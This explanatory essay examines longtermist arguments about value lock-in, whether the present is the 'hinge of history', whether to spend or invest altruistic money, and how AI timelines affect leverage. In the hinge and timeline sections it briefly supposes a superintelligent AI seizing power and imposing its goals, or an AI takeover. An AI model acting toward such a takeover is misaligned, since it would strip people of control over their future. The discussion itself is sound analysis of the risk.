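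An advancement or a speed-up doesn't require any state of society to last. A civilisation can change constantly and still be a year ahead of where it would have been. An advancement can be beneficial even if that difference is temporary. Suppose yearly value rises steadily from 1 to 10 over a thousand years and then stays at 10. Being a year ahead adds 0.009 in each of those thousand years, for a total of 9, and nothing after that.

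Advancing all progress by a year would be worth nine years of everything valuable in the world today, with no lock-in. But Ord suggests it might take something like the whole living population working for a year. In the example, increasing the chance of survival by one part in a million is worth eight such years, and Ord thinks it would be far easier to achieve.

Gains and enhancements normally need something to last, such as a species or a set of values. Ord's main worry about them is that somebody else would have made the same improvement later. A scientific discovery makes life better for everyone who comes later, but if another scientist would have made it ten years afterwards, the lasting benefit is at most an advancement. Ord thinks this objection is weakest for enhancements made before a lock-in, because nobody can make the same improvement once values are fixed. The most valuable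 kind of change in the table, apart from survival, therefore often relies on lock-in.

Speed-ups are a better rival, because their value grows with the length of the future and no state has to last. They face the same objection, though. People invented agriculture independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably brought its benefits forward without permanently speeding up history. The phonetic alphabet arose only once, which makes it a more plausible case. MacAskill thinks early inventions did have lasting effects, at least up to now, because innovation was rare before the industrial revolution and an early discovery could make every later generation richer. (This is closer to an advancement than to a speed-up.)

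### Large benefits for people alive soon

People can want to prevent extinction without caring about the distant future. The US government values reductions in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved. At the symposium, MacAskill calculated from this that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. Tremlett, who hosted the discussion, doubted that a figure designed for comparing much smaller safety measures could be applied at that scale.

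MacAskill doesn't expect anyone to spend such sums. But he expects extinction risks to attract much more money as people come to see them as real, whereas hardly anyone cares how people will use distant star systems. Work on improving the long-run future may therefore remain neglected and offer more leverage. Tyler John, a philosopher and grantmaker, objected that changes of trajectory are roughly long-term grabs for power, and powerful people compete for power all the time. But few are competing for power in the distant future, so he agreed that efforts aimed only at the distant future might be neglected.

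The eradication of smallpox shows how much good a project can do within a few decades. When the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, the disease was killing perhaps two million people a year. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The intensified campaign cost about $300 million at the time, or roughly $2 billion in today's money.

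The number of lives it saved depends on what would have happened otherwise:

| Without the campaign | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Two million deaths a year from 1980 to 2026 | About 90 million | About $20 |
| Two million deaths a year at first, halving every decade | About 29 million | About $70 |
| Someone else eradicates smallpox five years later | 10 million | $200 |

Even the lowest estimate makes the campaign about 20 times as cost-effective as the bednets in Greaves and MacAskill's comparison. But the estimates are averages for the whole campaign, and one more donation in 1970 might have achieved much more or much less. The table also excludes the money countries have saved by no longer having to vaccinate everyone against smallpox.

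Much of this success did come from an outcome that is hard to reverse. The smallpox virus infects only people, and survivors don't go on carrying it, so the disease could not return naturally once the last chain of infection was broken. Malaria, by contrast, came back in Sri Lanka after the country relaxed its efforts. Insecticide spraying had cut cases to fewer than 20 a year by 1963, but there were hundreds of thousands a year by the end of the decade. Smallpox had a true threshold at zero infections, and everyone knew where it was, which isn't the case for a tipping point in moral values.

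Permanence is only part of the explanation. If smallpox had been absent for only five years and then returned in full, the campaign would still have saved about 10 million lives at $200 each. Permanence made an excellent project several times better. Eradication also fixed only one fact about the world and left the future of values and institutions open. Even that fact is not completely secure, because laboratories in the United States and Russia still keep samples of the virus.

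### How long moral attitudes last

Changes in moral attitudes could also do good for a very long time without anyone locking them in. A positive change in people's moral views is generally more valuable the longer it is likely to last, according to the EA Forum's entry on cultural persistence, the survival of customs and beliefs over time. MacAskill suggests that the spread of broad values, such as liberal rather than authoritarian ones, may already have had lasting effects.

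Some attitudes have lasted for centuries. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth studied German towns where people had murdered Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50, blaming them for the plague. Nearly 600 years later, these towns had more attacks on Jews in the 1920s and gave more votes to the Nazi Party than comparable towns without medieval pogroms. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration. In *Understanding cultural persistence and change* (2020), Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn found that people whose ancestors lived through a more variable climate care less about tradition today. They suggest that customs are more worth keeping when each generation faces the same conditions as the last. If so, attitudes may become less durable when technology changes life quickly.

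Many studies of this kind may exaggerate persistence. Morgan Kelly (2019) explains in *The standard errors of persistence* that neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, which can make unrelated facts about the past and present look connected. When Kelly replaced the historical causes in well-known studies with random patterns that varied smoothly across the map, they often fitted the modern data better. The studies also mostly concern old attitudes that survived locally, which is poor evidence that a newly won reform will last.

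Other attitudes, such as Australians' views on obedience in children, have changed within a lifetime. MacAskill mentions an idea associated with the physicist Max Planck, that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works in the same way, each generation could improve on the last one's attitudes or lose what the last one got right.

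Even very durable attitudes fade quickly compared with the time a civilisation might last. Suppose a moral reform makes the world 1% better, and this effect halves every 500 years. Its total benefit is about seven years of the world's present value. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that a lock-in a century from now preserves whatever remains of the effect for a million years. About 87% would remain by then, so this chance is worth about 87 years of present value, 12 times the benefit without lock-in. But if the locked-in state would last only 10,000 years, the chance is worth less than one year, and most of the reform's value comes from the centuries in which its effect gradually fades.

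MacAskill thinks present changes matter in the long term mostly through their effect on later lock-ins, and compares this to one billiard ball striking another. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted, with amendments, for over two centuries. If the United States leads the development of superintelligent AI and builds permanent institutions on those values, the founders will have shaped the very distant future despite living centuries before the lock-in. This depends on each generation continuing to hold those values until then.

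## Whether a decisive period is near, and when to act

An altruist who expects lock-in within ten years should act now, because it will be too late to influence the outcome afterwards. If lock-in is a thousand years away, drift may erase present work, and an altruist may do better to save money or train successors. Many longtermists have sided with the first altruist. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we "live during the hinge of history", and the debate takes its name from that phrase.

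MacAskill finds two views behind the idea. The first is that we live in a "time of perils", in which we already have weapons that could kill everyone but not yet the wisdom or the settlements in space that would make us safe. The second, which he associates with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that value lock-in is close. They expect the first superintelligent AI to gain so much power that its goals, or those of whoever controls it, determine the rest of history. On either view, our time is special only if the stakes are high and people can do more about them now than later.

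### The argument from priors

MacAskill thinks we should start by treating ourselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, which is called the self-sampling assumption. By the same reasoning, a Scot's chance of being among the hundred funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If humanity settles just 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, there may be a trillion trillion people to come. Our chance of being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. With only 100 trillion people to come, the chance is one in 100 million.

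Evidence can overcome very low priors. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet we believe our eyes when someone deals it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill finds the claim that we live at the hinge of history "fishy" in the same way, because a mistake in our reasoning would explain why we believe it better than its being true would. People notice the events around them more easily than future ones they can't imagine, and those who want more work on extinction risk have a motive to overestimate the risk.

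He also gives an example of the temptation from the third century BC, when the adviser Li Si told the ruler of Qin that his chance to unify China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did unify China, but the dynasty fell about fifteen years later.

The evidence would have to be extraordinarily strong to overcome such a prior. A Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence as the number by which it multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. MacAskill notes that a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and that statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive". Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a factor of about 10 million. He doubts that informal arguments about future technology could be such strong evidence.

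### Two replies about where to start

Mogensen objects that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes humanity will survive and spread through space. Anyone who knew this would have no reason to worry about extinction, whereas Parfit called our time decisive because we might not survive it. Mogensen suggests assuming only that the expected number of future people is vast. The prior is then the average of 1/N over all possible population sizes N (counted in millions), which can be far higher than 1 divided by the average N. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the prior is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or one in 77,000. This is at least 13 orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

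The correction is sound, but it raises the prior much more for the time of perils than for lock-in, because extinction would make N small. After a lock-in of values, trillions of people might still be born, and in that case, on the self-sampling assumption, it would still be very unlikely that we are the influential ones.

Toby Ord's reply does apply to lock-in. He objects to spreading the probability evenly over a future with no definite end. A permanent lock-in can happen only once, so an early one rules out all later ones, and the chance that the first one happens in a given century should fall as we look further ahead. MacAskill reports that Ord would use a Jeffreys prior, a standard starting point when nobody knows how often an event tends to happen. After n periods without the event, the chance that it occurs in the next one is

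1 / (2n + 2)

Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a chance of about one in 4,000 for the coming century. Ord prefers to count lives, because a century with more people has more opportunities for something decisive to happen. If 100 billion people have lived so far and 10 billion live during the next century, ten periods with that many lives have passed, and the chance is about 4.5%.

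MacAskill replies that the answer depends heavily on what you count, and that the method would have predicted that the most influential people lived long ago. He adds that it would be a strange way to estimate your chance of being the most beautiful person ever. Ord accepts that the method doesn't suit beauty, but points out that the most beautiful person so far doesn't prevent a more beautiful one from being born later.

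The table shows how much the starting point matters. Each cell gives the probability after evidence of the stated strength.

| Prior | Bayes factor of 3 | Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, with 100 trillion people to come: 1 in 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 1 in a million |
| Mogensen's correction: 1 in 77,000 | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 770 |
| Ord's method, counting lives: 4.5% | 12% | 83% |

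The first two rows concern whether we are among the million most influential people, while the last concerns whether a decisive event happens this century. Ord seems right that the chance of a first lock-in should decline over time, which makes it hard to dismiss a lock-in soon on priors alone. But his method doesn't address whether anyone could influence the event. A civilisation could settle this century in the gradual way Baumann describes, without anyone having unusual leverage.

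An altruist deciding when to spend also needs to compare the present only with future times to which money or knowledge can be passed on. If that means the next thousand years, and each of the ten centuries is equally likely to be the most influential, this century has a one in ten chance. MacAskill accepts that this narrower claim is much more plausible, but points out that most reasons for thinking our time is special apply equally to the next few centuries.

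### Whether later generations will do better

MacAskill's second argument doesn't depend on priors. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that straw piles produced mice, and probably thought slavery was natural. They knew nothing about asteroid impacts and couldn't have prevented one. We would rather they had left any spare money to us than spent it on improving the distant future. Even in 1970, nobody had heard of nuclear winter. If knowledge keeps growing, our successors should be better at using resources than we are.

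The gain from waiting can be large. If we have a 60% chance of choosing the better of two projects and our successors have an 80% chance, passing the money on raises its expected value by a third. The argument does not imply waiting forever, because knowledge will eventually grow more slowly and less of the future will be left to improve.

Mogensen replies that the comparison with 1600 considers how the good done by direct spending has changed, but not how the good done by investing has changed. If both have risen tenfold since then, direct spending is getting better, but that gives us no reason to prefer investing. He also finds it surprising that later people would have more influence than earlier ones, since earlier people shape everything that later people can do. Someone in 1600 who promoted religious tolerance or better science may have achieved a great deal through us. Whether this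 counts against MacAskill depends on whether such work was spending or investment, and his definition doesn't make that clear.

Growing knowledge is still a good reason for patience if lock-in is distant. If it is close, wiser successors may arrive too late.

### Baumann's guess in 2019

Baumann shared MacAskill's suspicion of claims that our generation is special. In *How can we influence the long-term future?*, he guessed that a steady state was less than 50% likely to arrive within 1,000 years, assuming no extinction. He was sceptical that advanced AI was "around the corner". If the chance were the same every century, 50% over 1,000 years would be about 7% per century, which is close to the result of Ord's method when it counts lives.

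He reached the "frustrating conclusion" that our influence on the long-term future may be limited because values will change many times before anything settles. But he thought altruists had "precautionary reasons" to act as if they could influence the outcome, because they can achieve much more if this is true.

This reasoning can give great weight to an early lock-in even if it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 5% chance that lock-in comes in 50 years and a 95% chance that it comes in 1,000, and that drift erases a tenth of what remains of an achievement each decade, as assumed earlier. About 59% of the achievement would survive for 50 years, but less than 0.003% would survive for 1,000. The early lock-in then accounts for over 99.9% of the expected lasting effect. Baumann compared this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager and warned against giving it too much weight.

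He also suggested that technology might squeeze thousands of years of change into a short period, giving people alive today more influence over it. A reader objected that if events moved that fast, ordinary people would probably already have lost control of them. Baumann replied that people might still control the process by using AI as a tool, but he wasn't sure how strong this argument was. The same reader pointed out that AI arriving in 30 or 40 years would still be very close by historical standards. Baumann agreed, and said that preparing for that period might offer "the best shot".

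He held these views in 2019, before much of the AI progress that has since changed other people's minds. In his 2020 essay on attractors, he still treated it as an open question whether civilisation would ever settle.

### Why the period may be near

Even MacAskill's sceptical paper includes two arguments that our time is unusual. One is that everyone still lives on a single planet, so a message can reach anyone almost at once. Civilisation is also small compared with what it may become, so a given amount of money is an unusually large share of the total. The other argument is that economic growth is extraordinarily fast. If the economy grew by just 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would have to produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. So rapid growth can last for only a small part of a long history, and dangerous or decisive inventions are more likely to come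 during that period.

MacAskill thought these arguments made it plausible that influence will peak sometime in the next few millennia, but he saw little reason to single out this century. He added that fast change can reduce an altruist's influence, because long-term projects work best when the world is stable enough to plan for.

By 2025 he had largely changed his mind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he contrasted forecasts that extend broad historical trends with those based on a detailed understanding of what drives events. He had informally compared the two since first writing about the question, and thought the detailed approach had done better on the coronavirus pandemic, solar power and AI. He also pointed out that investment in AI was rising from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He therefore expected unusually fast progress over the next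 five to ten years. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, did not share many of these views.

This record is evidence against his earlier claim that people reason badly about new technology. It is much weaker evidence about lock-in, because forecasting solar prices well doesn't test anyone's ability to judge which events will matter in a million years.

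Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* cites forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that gave artificial general intelligence a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. MacAskill argues that a small lead in AI could quickly become a decisive one. He also argues that leaders would have strong reasons to secure their power, because new weapons and ideologies would threaten them and longer lives would let them enjoy it for longer.

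His estimate that this century will resolve about a third of the variance in the future's value is therefore a very strong claim. Suppose the future will be either good or bad, and the chance of a good one is 50%. For one event this century to remove a third of the variance, it would have to move that chance to either 79% or 21%. In the earlier example of two rival powers, where the chances were 60% and 40%, the contest removed only 4% of the variance. MacAskill gives no calculation behind his figure, so it is best read as a summary of his judgement.

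Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* claims that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. That claim is easier to accept, but less informative. Moorhouse puts the risk of extinction well below 1%, so on that estimate a 1% chance of lock-in would make the claim true. MacAskill and Assadi also call lock-in "reasonably likely", which is a stronger statement. Neither the estimate of variance nor the comparison with extinction is directly about leverage, because forces that few people can affect could decide a great deal this century.

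The state of AI in 2026 left room for disagreement about how near the decisive period is. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours judged some of the year's evidence impressive but less decisive than it first looked. Models still had trouble with complex real-world tasks, which researchers were testing with simulated vending machines, an "AI Village" that organised live events, and a real café and shop whose AI managers dealt with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin considers the gap between how well models do tidy and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence. The gap matters a lot for lock-in because an institution meant to enforce a constitution for centuries would constantly face messy situations.

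### The first few years of power

Because of lock-in escape velocity, the decisive period could also begin before AI can enforce anything permanently. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a dictator who secures power for ten years, uses them to gain twenty more, and acquires advanced AI during those twenty. The most important contest would then have been the original struggle for power, which may have looked like ordinary politics.

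Control can also increase in stages. *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that a group might at first secure only its own position and fix particular laws later. Surveillance meant to prevent biological attacks could also help a government stay in office. MacAskill expects few rulers to stop extending their control voluntarily, because they can better promote whatever they value by keeping power, and may think it reckless to let a worse regime take over.

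This doesn't necessarily make the earliest stage the best time to resist. In the earlier example of a regime that faced a 10% risk of overthrow in each of twenty periods, removing it at the start prevents a 12% chance of near-permanent rule. If it survives the first ten periods, removing it then prevents a 35% chance. Early resistance therefore does more good for the same effort only if removing the regime becomes at least about three times as hard in the meantime. It probably would, since the regime spends that time entrenching itself. But there may be many ambitious rulers at the start, most of whom will never come close to permanent power, and an altruist who opposes them all could put only a little effort into each.

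MacAskill thinks good decisions could build on each other in the same way. A government might agree to a one-month pause in AI development much more readily than to one lasting several decades, and at the end of the month it might see good reasons to extend the pause.

### Spending now or investing

Money that altruists don't spend can grow. MacAskill calculates that at a real return of 5% a year, a sum becomes 17,000 times as large in 200 years. If the return is one percentage point higher than the growth of the world economy, the sum's share of the economy grows sevenfold over the same period. He bases his discussion on a model by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the good done at any time depends on the amount spent, how quickly returns diminish as spending rises, and how good the opportunities are at that time.

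A simplified version shows how the answer depends on leverage. Let r be the yearly return on investment, d the rate at which leverage falls, and h the yearly chance that lock-in, theft or a change of heart makes the savings useless. A pound that someone invests and spends after n years is then expected to do

e^((r − d − h) × n)

times as much good as a pound spent today. Waiting pays if r is greater than d + h. With a return of 5%, leverage falling by 2% a year and a 1% yearly chance of failure, money does 2.7 times as much good after 50 years. If the chance of failure is 5% a year, it does only 0.37 times as much.

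If leverage stays flat, as in the averaging model, d is zero and the date of an action makes no difference in itself. When to act then depends on financial returns and the risk of waiting too long. If leverage falls steadily, as in the urn model, waiting is worthwhile only when investments grow faster than the cost of influence. When both grow at the same rate, any risk of losing the money is a reason to spend it early.

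Thresholds give the best reason to hold effort back. In the contest model, a point of power in a close contest was worth 7.6 times the average. Suppose that money saved for such a contest achieves nothing unless its owners recognise the contest in time. Ignoring investment returns, saving the money then beats spending it at average leverage if the owners have more than about a 13% chance of recognising the contest. Even that chance may be optimistic, given how poorly people have identified such moments in the past.

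If lock-in is near, spending soon can be better than investing to give later. The Metaculus forecast of a 77% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2045 implies about a 7% chance each year over twenty years. If such AI always brought immediate lock-in, the annual chance of lock-in, h, would exceed a 5% return, and altruists should spend their money soon. If it did so in only half of cases, h would be under 4%, and investing would again be better as long as leverage didn't fall. MacAskill doesn't say that such AI always leads to lock-in, so even people who accept the forecast can disagree about whether to spend or invest.

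The best plan is usually to spend some money now and save the rest, because extra spending at any one time tends to achieve less and less. Suppose that each doubling of spending in a period adds the same amount of good, that a doubling now adds three times as much as a doubling later, and that the savings can't be lost. The best plan is then to spend three-quarters of the money now and invest the rest. The return on investment doesn't affect this split, because it adds the same amount of good however much one saves. So even an altruist who is sure that the present is the most influential time has reason to save some money.

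### Preparing for early or late AI

Altruists can choose which possible arrival date of advanced AI to prepare for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much good people could do if AI fully automates its own research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each scenario is.

Many people think preparing for early AI gives them the most leverage, because fewer people are working on the problem and the risk of AI takeover is higher. But the benefit of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one. Two contributors, Mia and Will, estimated the chance of a near-best future if AI doesn't take over. In the table, Mia's figure comes first in each cell, and each row assumes success in the rows above it.

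| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by a tiny group | 76%; 80.1% | 80%; 86.5% | 75%; 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97%; 98.5% | 96%; 97% | 95%; 95.5% |
| Enough powerful people having good enough values | 57%; 16% | 65%; 19.5% | 55%; 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50%; 34.5% | 55%; 41.6% | 40%; 40.1% |
| All four | 21%; 4.4% | 27%; 6.8% | 16%; 4.2% |

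(For 2045, Forethought gives Mia's total as 14%, but her four figures multiply to 16%.)

The middle scenario, 2035, comes out best for both of them. In 2027, sudden progress would make it easier for a small group to seize power. They think China is much more likely to lead in AI by 2045, which they expect to increase the danger of concentrated power. On their figures, preventing a takeover is worth about 30% to 50% more in 2035 than in 2027. Reducing the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

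Forethought gives different advice for different kinds of work:

- **Direct work against AI takeover.** Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably concentrate on early AI, where skilled people will be scarcer than money.
- **Funding for work against AI takeover.** Donors should plan for a date closer to 2035, because new organisations need time before they can use large sums well. Later, donors may also be able to pay for AI workers, which would be much easier to hire in large numbers than people.
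- **Improving the future if AI doesn't take over.** This work probably has the most leverage if AI arrives more than ten years from now, since takeover is then less likely to make it irrelevant.

One reason for patience is that the effective altruism community may keep growing. It has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would make it two to six times as large. But it could also shrink, lose its money or change its values. Its members now have close ties to the leading AI companies but might not have them with a government project or Chinese developers, so its influence over AI might also fall.

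The contributors describe many of their numbers as guesses and say that 2027 could have come out ahead if they had made the estimates on another day, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. Their more important point is that leverage can peak at different times for different people. A researcher and a donor with the same values and the same forecast might reasonably prepare for dates eight years apart.

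The likelihood of each scenario still matters. If a project would do twice as much good in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, but the 2027 scenario is three times as likely, preparing for 2027 does more good in expectation.

Altruists can also try to delay the decisive moment. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and treaties that expire unless governments renew them. Such measures would leave more time to learn and make saving for later less risky by lowering the yearly chance of lock-in. Delaying AI itself involves a harder trade-off. It would give institutions longer to prepare, but Forethought warns that it could prolong exposure to war and engineered pandemics, and give authoritarian governments more influence by the time the technology arrives.
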